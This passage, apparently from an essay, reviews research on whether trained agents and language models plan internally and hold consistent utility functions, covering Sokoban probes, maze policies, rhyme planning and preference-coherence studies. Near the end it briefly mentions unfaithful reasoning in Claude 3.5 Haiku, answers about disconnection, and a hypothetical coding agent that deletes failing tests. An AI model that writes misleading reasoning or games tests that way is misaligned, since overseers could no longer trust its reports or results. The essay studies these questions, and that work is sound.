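where g is the list of activations and w(k) is a list of weights learned from examples, and picks the answer with the highest score. If a probe can read off the moves an agent will make twenty steps later, the network may contain a plan.

Probes can also succeed when there is no plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, but counting in twos takes no planning. Networks also hold information that they never use. So after probing, researchers change the activations during a run. They might add w(k) to g, which pushes the network towards representing answer k, or copy in activations from a run on a different input (activation patching). If those activations are the plan, the agent should carry out the altered plan.

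### A plan for pushing boxes

The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a network for such games. It keeps a memory from one step to the next, and the version later researchers studied runs its three layers three times before every move. Its training is model-free, and it has no built-in search procedure. Yet it solved more levels when it had to wait before its first move, which suggested it was using the time to plan.

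In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for calling this planning. The agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. To test the first condition, they trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if it ever does, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if it ever does. Each probe was given only the 32 activations that one layer holds for that square, but it did far better than a probe given the board itself. When they drew the predictions for a whole board as arrows, the arrows mostly joined up into routes from boxes to targets.

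The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is less direct. In some levels, the decoded plan began with a short route that couldn't work and then changed to a longer one that could. Bush and colleagues also held the agent still for its first five steps in 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. Over those rounds, the decoded plan came to match the agent's later moves more closely.

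For the third condition, they built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" weights at squares along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. For changes to the final layer, the table gives the share of levels the agent then solved by the long route.

| Change to the plan | Weights from trained probes | Random weights of similar size |
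|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long way round | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Agent pushes a box the long way round | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Those levels were simple and hand-made. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on hard levels in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. Changing a box's planned direction changed the agent's action to match in 49 per cent of cases. The network tended to reject changes that would obviously jam the level, so the figure rose to 82.5 per cent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. When they stopped interfering, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. A controller correcting a disturbance and a maximizer replanning would both do this.

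Six extra steps of thinking time raised the network's success rate by 4.7 per cent, and the gain was larger on levels with longer solutions. The benefit fell slightly beyond 16 steps. Much of the gain seems to come from not pushing boxes too soon. On levels where placing the first box can block the rest, the network without extra time pushed that box onto its target about four steps too early.

The network also takes extra steps that give it more time to plan. It sometimes walks in a circle before a push it can't undo, although every step reduces its reward by 0.1, and its decoded plan changes 60 per cent faster during these circles than at other times. Circling would not help a policy that only looked up stored responses in a table.

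### How the network chooses a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the network's planning procedure from its weights. Each of the three layers has 32 channels, which are grids of numbers laid over the board. Of the 96 channels, 59 hold parts of the plan. For example, a high number at a square in a "box moves right" channel means the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Erasing what these 59 channels carried over from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5 per cent. The larger number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of the 59 still lowered the share by 41.3 per cent.

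The network builds a route roughly as follows:

1. It marks moves that lead away from each box and moves that lead into each target.
2. In each round of computation, learned weights extend these fragments by a few squares, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which the same weights carry back along a fragment until the fragment disappears and another route can replace it.
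4. Where two routes leave a square in different directions, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The weights in the second step amount to part of a world model, since they encode where a box ends up after each push. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level when Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied these weights by 1.4.

Whether this counts as search is less obvious. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network didn't search. They couldn't find a value attached to each plan, and the benefit of thinking time didn't correlate with how much work A*, a standard search algorithm, needed on the same level. By 2025, they were calling the network a mesa-optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. The network generates competing routes and selects one, so "internal search" seems a fair description.

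The comparison between routes is crude, though. Every step reduces reward, so an agent that calculated reward would give a longer route a lower score. The channels don't record length. The network usually picks the shorter route only because that route's two ends meet sooner. If a route grew by one square at each end per round, a six-square route would join up after three rounds and a ten-square route after five. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the network take the longer of two routes. Describing the network as a reward maximizer predicts its behavior well on ordinary levels, but would not have predicted that result.

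The same mechanisms appeared in four other networks that Bush and colleagues trained separately. All of them had the same architecture, whose memory is laid out like the board, which probably makes this kind of plan easier for a network to learn and for researchers to find. Bush and colleagues also report some evidence of planning in a simple version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban agent of a different design, but they regard it as an open question whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment will learn to plan.

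### Cheese or corner

The best early evidence for the controller view comes from a network that navigates mazes to find cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained it in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five squares. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and headed for the top right. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) investigated what determined where the network went. Turner, who co-developed shard theory, supervised the project.

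The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner divide at some square. Using three distances, including the distance from that square to the cheese, they predicted which way the network would go with 82.4 per cent accuracy. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time. The distances matter, but they leave much of the network's choice unexplained.

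The straight-line distance to the cheese affected the network's choice even after Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps. A maximizer that put fixed values on the cheese and the corner, and subtracted a penalty for each step, would also choose the cheese whenever it was close enough. But only the length of the route would matter to that choice, so cheese just behind a wall would be no more attractive if the way round was long. A drive that switches on when cheese appears nearby would pull the network toward that cheese despite the long route.

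Halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the activity in these channels with their activity from another maze. The network's preferred move at the dividing square changed in 40 per cent of cases if the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, compared with 11 per cent if it was in the same place. They could often redirect the network towards a chosen part of the maze by raising just one of 32,768 activations. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

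Mini and colleagues also altered the two goals separately. They weakened the pull of the cheese by recording the network's activity with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracting the difference as the network ran. Adding a similar difference for the corner made the network more likely to head there. The two changes could be combined without interfering with each other. However, adding the cheese difference didn't strengthen the pull of the cheese, and subtracting the corner difference didn't make the network avoid the corner, so neither goal could be both strengthened and weakened this way. They concluded that policy networks in general may be well described as pursuing several goals that depend on context. One type of maze is limited evidence for such a general claim, although most of the distance effects reappeared in over a dozen networks trained with the cheese in larger or smaller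 regions.

Mini and colleagues looked for representations of where the network was going, so their study doesn't show whether it plans its route. The Sokoban researchers looked for representations of how their network would reach its goal. A network could have both a changeable destination and a planner that finds a route to it.

### Rhymes and articles

Language models' activations are less convenient to study, so researchers have tested the models on small tasks in which an early word depends on a later one. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" instead of "a", the model has to represent the word "accountant" before it writes the article. Only the models with at least 14 billion parameters reliably produced "an" when needed, and the two smallest always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model had features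 for the coming noun, and setting them to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five in cases where a model had failed made "an" much more likely.

Longer plans were rarer. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had given Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model replied with a line ending in "starving rabbit". They found that the model represented "rabbit" in advance, and that changing this representation changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen could change the final rhyme in the larger Qwen-3 models, but the words before it didn't lead into the new rhyme any better than the original words had.

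The Qwen-3 models mostly use a simpler routine. Features for "near the end of a line" become active, which causes the model to attend to the end of the previous line and retrieve its sound. That sound then guides the choice of the line's last word. This closely resembles a context-triggered controller, with the rhyme as its reference value. Hanna and Ameisen also suspect that these models learn planning separately for each kind of task where it reduces training error enough to justify the capacity it uses.

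*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that a probe can find information in a model's activity that has little effect on the model's output. Ma and Rui probed models from three families at the line break between two rhyming lines, and in the largest model of each family the probe could read the coming rhyme. They then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the replacement produced the other rhyme 63 per cent of the time at the most effective layer. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect at any layer, because those models still relied on the last word of the first line. The test used only five pairs of prompts, and the uncertainty range for the 63 per cent figure is 48 to 78, but the difference between the models is much larger than that uncertainty.

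These results come mostly from models far weaker than those behind current coding agents, and planning increased with model size in the tests. Hanna and Ameisen also point out that ordinary language-model training supplies the correct next word even after the model has planned badly. In reinforcement learning on its own output, the model has to continue from its mistakes, so this training may put more pressure on it to plan.

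### A language model in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines both kinds of test on one agent. The researchers asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to walk to a goal square on a grid. The agent saw the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from fully open to maze-like.

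The researchers compared each of the agent's moves with the best available ones. Every move was optimal on open grids, but only 66.6 per cent were in mazes. Averaged over wall densities, accuracy fell from 97.3 per cent on the smallest grids to 78.7 per cent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the agent wasn't relying on quirks of the layout.

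It also handled intermediate goals well, fetching the key and reaching the goal every time a locked door blocked the way. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves went towards it. In a grid with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key on it 67 per cent of the time. The researchers suspect that keys are associated with progress in games, and that the model doesn't always suppress this association. An agent optimising only for reaching the goal would have no reason to favour the key. The preference is usually weak, though, since the agent left the key alone in most runs without a door.

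To look for a map inside the network, the researchers trained probes to decode what was in each square. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe was 39 per cent accurate and a small neural network was nearly 76 per cent accurate. The neural network's maps placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but were vague about walls. About 58 per cent of the agent's mistaken moves would have been optimal if the decoded map had been correct. The researchers take this as a sign that many of the agent's failures come from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. They may be right, but often two of the four directions lead towards a goal, so some mistakes would count as optimal on almost any inaccurate map. The agent's moves also fit the true grid slightly better overall than the decoded one, at about 87 per cent compared with 82 per cent.

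The evidence for plans is weaker. Researchers used a decoder to read the agent's next ten moves all at once, so that its later predictions couldn't depend on its earlier ones. It got the first five moves right in 7.3 per cent of episodes, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. But paths often run straight for several squares, so a decoder could also beat random guessing by identifying the first move and repeating it. When the researchers changed the activity at a single layer after moving the agent or goal in the input, the agent's behaviour didn't change. It changed only when they altered all the layers together at certain points in the text. Nobody has yet altered a plan inside this agent and watched it carry out the new one, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban.

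### Searching in writing

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. It can list three ways to fix a bug, predict what would go wrong with each, and choose one. This is search by any reasonable definition, and it is visible in the text without a probe. Whether the search is inside the policy depends on what we count as an action. If every written word is an action, the policy may be a reactive network that picks one word at a time and uses the text so far as scratch paper. If only the edit to the code is an action, the policy includes everything written beforehand, so it includes the search. The second definition is more useful for predicting what a coding agent does to a user's files.

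Training can produce this ability in several ways. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes Searchformer, a network that learned Sokoban by imitating the steps of the search algorithm A* and then learned to use fewer steps. It also describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned a cycle of reflecting, acting and exploring, first from examples of the format and then from reinforcement learning. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a mathematical proof that reinforcement learning can produce this ability in agents that explore a tree. So the general claim that trained policies lack search is no longer tenable, although any particular policy may still lack it.

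Models that write out their options do not always compare them in writing. The grid-world researchers also hid distant squares until the agent came near them, which made it important to remember where it had already been. GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps needlessly and walked towards known dead ends. Its reasoning was almost entirely about the next step and rarely about its past moves. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, had the same narrow focus. The researchers attributed this to a lack of similar problems in training, which would fit the view that these models plan where training has taught them to.

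The written comparison may also have little to do with the choice. Hanna and Ameisen mention cases of unfaithful reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the model had planned for a particular answer and wrote working that led to it. In GPT-OSS-20B, the written reasoning does seem to have some effect on the choice. The probability of the chosen move was close to 1 once the reasoning was complete, and a decoder could read the next move from the activations 66 per cent of the time after reasoning, compared with 42 per cent before. Over the same period, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75 to 60 per cent. The model seems to go from representing the grid to representing what to do next. That is consistent with a finished search, but a single rule applied slowly would produce much the same results.

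### What a planner is for

Finding a planner inside a network doesn't settle what the plans are for. The Sokoban network plans many moves ahead, but it reads the target positions off the board, and they change from level to level. In control terms, the sensed quantity is the number of boxes off their targets, the reference value is zero, and the planner works out how to get there. This is Demski's arrangement of selection inside a controller. The game ends when the last box is in place, so these experiments can't show whether the network would have pursued any goal afterwards.

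The absence of a planner is equally inconclusive, because a network that only copies a planner's moves can still act as if it maximized something. Extra thinking time would distinguish this network from a planner, since only the planner would benefit. This test would not show whether the planner has one lasting goal or takes a new one from each context.

To find a lasting goal, researchers would have to show that the same representation of what is valuable guides an agent's plans across very different tasks, and that changing this representation changes the plans in all of them. The maze experiments came closest to this test, but they covered only one task and found two goals that could be altered separately. None of the language-model experiments attempted it. They looked for representations of an upcoming word or move, which a model could have whether its goal lasted for one line of verse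 or across all its tasks.

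## Do language models' choices fit a utility function?

Researchers can also look for lasting preferences without examining the network's internals. They ask a language model to choose between thousands of pairs of outcomes, then check whether assigning each outcome a single number can reproduce its answers. If so, the model chooses as though it had a utility function, at least when answering questions of this kind. The same numbers may or may not predict what it does while working on a task.

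### From answers to utilities

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is the study that most later work responds to. Each question described two states of the world, such as receiving a kayak and a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and the model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times, swapping the order of the options, and recorded how often the model chose each one.

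They then fitted a random-utility model, which treats the utility of an outcome as a number that varies a little each time the outcome comes up. In their version, outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the bell curve's cumulative probability, so Φ(0) is 50 per cent, Φ(1) is 84 per cent and Φ(2) is 98 per cent.

Suppose a model prefers the fall in poverty to a $500,000 gift 84 per cent of the time, and the gift to the kayak 69 per cent of the time. For simplicity, suppose also that every outcome has a variance of ½, so the square root of any two outcomes' summed variances is 1. The fall in poverty must then have a utility 1 higher than the gift, because Φ(1) is about 0.84, and the gift must have a utility 0.5 higher than the kayak, because Φ(0.5) is about 0.69. If the kayak has a utility of 0, the gift has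 0.5 and the fall in poverty 1.5.

These numbers also predict that the model will prefer the fall in poverty to the kayak Φ(1.5), or 93 per cent, of the time, even though that pair was not used in the fitting. Researchers hold back some pairs to test such predictions. If the real figure is 60 per cent, the utilities have the right order but the wrong spacing, whereas if it is 30 per cent, the model's preferences form a cycle that no set of utilities can fit. Mazeika and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it picked the right favourite, so this one would count as correct even if the real figure were 60 per cent.

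"Utility Engineering" (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested 23 models, from small open models to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on choices between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes. Models that did better on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, were more decisive, and the utilities fitted to their choices predicted held-out choices more accurately. Their preferences were also less often circular, as when a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers would make a quarter of all triples circular, since two of the eight ways to answer the three questions are circular. For the largest models the figure was below 1 per cent. Linear probes could also predict the utilities from the larger models' activations, although this doesn't show that the models use this information when choosing.

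The controller account can explain all of this. The questions share a format, so they would trigger the same routine, perhaps one that rates how good each option sounds and picks the one with the higher rating. Any routine that rates each option independently will produce a ranking without cycles, apart from noise. The fit is therefore good evidence that large models answer these questions consistently, but both a maximizer and a context-triggered controller could do that.

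### Gambles

Expected-utility theory's strictest requirement is that a gamble's utility equal the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if $100 has a utility of 2 and nothing has a utility of 0, an even chance of $100 or nothing should have a utility of 1. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by treating each gamble as one more outcome and fitting a utility to it. On average, the gap between the fitted utility and the one the theory requires was smaller for more capable models.

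More capable models also tended to fit expected utility better when the question didn't state the odds. For instance, a model's utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should equal the average of its utilities for each possible candidate winning, weighted by their chances. Across models, the gap between the utility of an uncertain outcome and this kind of average had a correlation of −0.68 with MMLU score.

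This result is better evidence for the maximizer description than the absence of circular preferences, because the test is stricter than the theory requires. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem derives utilities from the gambles an agent finds equally good, while Mazeika and colleagues estimated them from how often a model changes its answer. A perfect expected-utility maximizer could be just as decisive about small differences as about large ones, so the two scales did not have to agree. However, a small average gap is compatible with systematic mistakes on particular gambles, such as those in the Allais paradox. A routine that rates a gamble by roughly averaging how good its prizes sound would also do well on the test, even if nothing outside the questionnaire used its ratings.

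### Wording, order and forced choice

The most widely discussed result concerned human lives. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of people from different countries, and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a × ln N + b

If two countries have the same slope a, then N₁ lives in one are worth N₂ lives in the other when

N₁ / N₂ = exp( (b₂ − b₁) / a )

By this method, GPT-4o would exchange about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Such figures are fragile because the exchange ratio depends exponentially on the gap between the two curves. With a slope of 0.5, a gap of 1.15 gives a ratio of 10 to 1, while a gap of 0.35 gives only 2 to 1.

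In an online discussion of the results, a critic reran the experiment with the released code and then changed the wording. The original question asks which of two states of the world the model would prefer, without mentioning that saving one group means losing the other. When the critic added to each option who would die, GPT-4o's rate fell from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7, and its rate for Christian and atheist lives fell from 5.9 to 1.4. The order of the groups stayed the same in both cases.

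The critic suspected that the models were comparing two pieces of news. It is plainly good news that a Nigerian has survived malaria, but the same news about somebody in the United States also tells us that people there may be catching malaria. A model could therefore prefer the Nigerian news without valuing Nigerian lives more.

A co-author of the study replied that the options were meant to be read as news, and that the new wording describes different states of the world, so the utilities needn't match. This is a fair defence of the fitting method, but it doesn't justify describing the results as the value a model places on a life. The co-author also agreed that the models have no single utility function, and said that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1.

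Other critics objected to forcing a choice. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes a retest that used a rating scale for the same countries. The scores were more uniform across countries when the scale included a neutral midpoint, and a hierarchy appeared without one.

Mazeika and colleagues found that when models have no clear preference between two outcomes, they often give the same letter whichever outcome it stands for. GPT-4o tended to say "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Averaging over both orders turns this habit into a 50 per cent preference, and it made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices in a wide range of models. This is good evidence that order effects often express indifference. But a model that rates two groups as equal when allowed to can still lean slightly towards one when forced to choose, and the exchange-rate formula can turn that slight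 leaning into a large ratio.

Other changes made little difference. GPT-4o and its smaller version each gave closely correlated utilities when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put the question after a long software-repair log. A context-triggered controller might have answered differently in the middle of a coding job, although the same question may trigger the same routine wherever it appears.

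### More of the same thing

If a utility function describes a model's values, it should also hold for new outcomes. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* by taking outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and writing seven versions of each, every one slightly more attractive than the last. A set about a new medicine, for example, might range from slightly milder symptoms to a cure. They kept 100 sets whose order a separate model could reliably work out, then had models compare every version with 30 other outcomes, repeating each comparison 20 times.

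A coherent model should choose each improved version at least as often as the one before it. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the model's preference never fell from one version to the next.

| Model | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model. The largest model did worse than the middle one in both columns, which is some evidence against steady improvement with scale, though three models from one family are a small sample.

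A single changed answer out of 20 is enough for a dip, which makes the measure harsh. But a model that always said "A" would still pass, because it would choose each version exactly half the time. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how incoherent a model is overall, and Ajayi and colleagues also used measures of the general trend.

Neither description easily explains the dips. A maximizer should never like a better version less. A controller with a "good enough" standard would stop distinguishing between versions once they met it, but it would have no reason to start rejecting them. A simpler explanation is that the models respond partly to wording that has little to do with how good the outcome is.

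Amounts of money raise a similar problem. If a model estimates that a shopper would pay $50 for a lamp and $30 for a clock, it should also estimate that she would need to be paid $20 to swap the lamp for the clock. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) checked judgments like these and concluded that no single utility function summarizes them faithfully. The judgments concern somebody else's preferences, so the result is more relevant to assistants that shop for users than to what the models themselves might want.

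### One ordering or several?

A random-utility model treats inconsistent answers as noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, suggest that a model may instead switch between several rankings. Suppose it has three, and uses each a third of the time:

1. x, then y, then z
2. y, then z, then x
3. z, then x, then y

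A language model's overall preferences can form a circle even if it answers each question from a consistent ranking. If the model picks at random, with equal probability, among the rankings x > y > z, y > z > x and z > x > y, it will prefer x to y two times out of three, because two of the rankings put x higher. It will prefer y to z and z to x just as often.

Chawla and colleagues gave seven open models four tasks with 50 items each. The models compared jokes, people to sacrifice in a car accident, the populations of American cities and the half-lives of atoms. The test was whether a model that usually chose x over y and y over z also chose x over z at least as often as it made the more frequent of those two choices. Every model violated this condition on every task by more than chance would explain, even with the wording and the order of the options fixed.

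This is weaker evidence against a single ranking than it might seem, because the test assumes that every item's utility is equally noisy. Mazeika and colleagues allowed each outcome its own variance. If the kayak's variance rises from 0.5 to 24.5, the model prefers the money to the kayak 54 per cent of the time and the fall in poverty to the kayak 62 per cent of the time. Because 62 per cent is well below 84, the preferences fail the test even though one ranking produced them. A cycle of preferences is stronger evidence against a single ranking. For example, GPT-OSS-20B favoured sacrificing a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman before the athlete.

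Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, though, the mixture put essentially all its weight on one ranking. Fitting OLMo 3 7B's comparisons of city populations took one of the largest mixtures, the equivalent of nearly five rankings. Because the question is factual, these rankings probably don't represent separate value systems, and some may just be different ways of guessing.

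In shard theory, a policy's priorities also change, but they change with the context. In these experiments, the models were inconsistent even when the context stayed the same. A controller account would need to explain what, other than the randomness in how a model picks its words, changes the ranking when the prompt stays the same.

### Trade-offs in economic tasks

A model's strange choice can come from an unusual preference, an inconsistent one, or a failure to understand the task. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard et al., 2026) separates these causes by giving each model three scores. The litmus score measures how the model trades one aim against another, and the reliability score measures how consistently it makes that trade-off. The competency score measures how well it does the same or a very similar task when given only one clearly stated aim.

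Suppose an agent assigns workers to tasks, and its assignments end up halfway between the most productive and the most equal. The agent may value both aims, switch erratically between them, or be unable to find the most productive assignment. The litmus score alone wouldn't distinguish these cases.

Fish and colleagues ran three such tests. The first offers a choice between less money sooner and more money later. A model that prefers $110 next year to $100 today, but then prefers $100 today to $120 next year, is not trading off time and money consistently. The second test has the agent divide up work repeatedly, and the third has several agents set prices, where they can either compete or collude. Among models released between May 2024 and November 2025, the newer ones were generally more reliable and more competent, and the vast majority of recent models scored high on both.

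The patience scores also barely changed across 36 versions of the prompt. The exchange rates for lives were much less stable, perhaps because a sum of money on a given date is less ambiguous than news about strangers.

Both descriptions predict that a well-trained agent will make a steady trade-off within one kind of job. The controller account allows a different trade-off in every kind of job, while the claim that one utility function governs everything doesn't. Fish and colleagues found that models that favoured equality when dividing up work also showed more bias toward the Democratic Party in two separate evaluations of political bias. Something seems to carry over between quite different settings, but a correlation across models doesn't show that any one model makes the same trade-off in both.

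### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Mistakes also contain information about goals. An agent that goes wrong in the same way every time might be pursuing the wrong goal, whereas no stable goal is likely to explain mistakes that differ on every attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure the difference by splitting error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

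error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much the results differ from each other. Suppose two coding agents each fail two of ten tests on every run. One always fails the same two, so its error of 0.2 is all bias and its incoherence is 0. The other fails a random two each run, so it passes each test 80 per cent of the time. Its squared bias is 0.2², or 0.04, and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. Its total error is also 0.2, but its incoherence is 0.16 / 0.2, or 80 per cent.

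Hägele and colleagues generally ran each question at least 30 times, on Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included exams, software repairs and questionnaires about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hard questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but much more incoherent.

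Long reasoning doesn't necessarily cause the inconsistency. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. A model that reasons for unusually long on a question may do so because it is unsure of the answer.

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but less consistent errors on the hardest ones, although Hägele and colleagues describe the second trend as noisy. Part of the second trend may arise because a model can score as more incoherent just by making fewer random mistakes. If a model fails each test at random with probability p, its incoherence is 1 − p, so cutting its failures from 40 to 20 per cent raises its incoherence from 60 to 80 per cent.

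Hägele and colleagues also trained small language models to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. They conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps. But the training examples followed the optimizer's own path, so the models got little of the practice at recovering from their own errors that reinforcement learning would have given them.

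Hägele and colleagues claim more broadly that language models, before reinforcement learning, are dynamical systems but not optimizers. A dynamical system is anything whose present state determines, perhaps with some randomness, its next state. They point out that almost none of the possible dynamical systems optimize a fixed objective, and conclude that we shouldn't expect a model to do so without considerable effort. The conclusion is reasonable, but the argument from rarity is weak, because systems that write grammatical English are also vanishingly rare among all possible systems, and training reliably finds them.

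Variance on exam answers is only loosely related to goals. An agent that has a strong goal of answering correctly may still guess differently each time if it doesn't know the answer. The software repairs are more relevant because their measure depends on what the agent's actions achieved. The safety questionnaires are the most closely related to goals. Sonnet 4 answered differently on nearly every attempt when asked about being disconnected, which counts against it having a strong, settled preference about disconnection, or at least one that it would report.

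Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge that their tasks had no meaningful gap between what training rewarded and what the designers wanted. They worry that where such a gap exists, it would cause most of the errors of very capable models. For example, a coding agent that had learned to delete failing tests might do so every time.

The controller account predicts that the variance of an agent's results will level off if the agent corrects its errors well. In the earlier example of the boat in the channel, the gusts of wind have a variance of 4. With a gain of 0.618, the variance of the boat's position settles at about 4.7. With no controller, it grows by 4 at every step and reaches 400 after 100 steps. Hägele and colleagues also say that variance usually builds up unless something corrects it. So if an agent's results become less predictable the longer it works, it is a poor controller of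 those results as well as a poor maximizer.

### Do models act on the preferences they report?

Most of the evidence so far consists of models' answers to questions. Mazeika and colleagues went a little further by asking open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The critic who had changed the wording objected that this tests only what models say they would do. The study's author replied that what a language model says is effectively what it does, and the critic answered that no painting was at risk and that the models could tell. The author's reply is true of a chatbot in a narrow sense, but the museum question is still a question about preferences. A coding agent has many chances to act on a preference without being asked about it.

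Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model's preferences affect the quality of its work. They fitted utilities for seven models in four areas, including countries, religions and political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average. They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt said that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The model had ranked this outcome high for one version of the work and low for the other. A panel of three other models judged which version was better without seeing the promised outcome.

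The same panel also judged the effect of other changes to the prompt:

| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won |
|---|---|
| A prize the model ranks high instead of low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause as the prize instead of no cause | 40.5% |

The figure for preferred prizes is indistinguishable from chance, with an uncertainty range of 48.7 to 53.6 per cent. The models could have done better, since their work improved when they were asked to put in more effort. An agent that used its reported utilities to decide how hard to work should have done better work for the prizes it preferred.

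The controller account predicts most of the results in the table. On this account, the request sets a standard for the work, words such as "world-class" raise it, and the prize does not affect it. Harmful causes did lower quality, but Zhou and Ackerman chose ones that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the drop could be a trained reaction to harmful content.

The maximizer description could still be right if the models didn't believe in the sponsor. This is plausible, but the harmful prizes were just as fictional and still made a difference. The contrast between prizes may also have been too weak, since most were lives saved and even a low-ranked one was a good cause. But the models did no better for their preferred prizes than when the prompt offered no prize, which is hard to reconcile with utilities that motivate effort.

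Slama and colleagues (2026), cited by Zhou and Ackerman, found that models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Advising on a donation is close to the original questionnaire, because the model is again comparing outcomes in words. A harder test would be to give an agent a long job and a budget, and check whether it spends the money according to the utilities it reported beforehand.

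## Do trained agents respond to changed consequences or to familiar cues?

An agent's ordinary behavior rarely shows whether it is responding to familiar cues or to a valuable outcome, because the two usually occur together. Psychologists separate them by changing one and keeping the other fixed. Researchers can do the same with a trained policy, using one test from research on control in people and another from research on animal learning.

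### Pushing on a quantity

The disturbance test comes from Powers's perceptual control theory. An experimenter guesses which quantity a system controls and works out how far a push would move that quantity if nothing resisted. She then gives the push and measures how far the quantity moves. If it hardly moves because the system's own actions cancelled the push, her guess is probably right. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, lists the claim that this test works among the theory's key predictions.

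Powers, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Perceptual Control Theory*, give the arithmetic for a controller that has settled. In simplified notation, it is

p = (G × r + d) / (1 + G)

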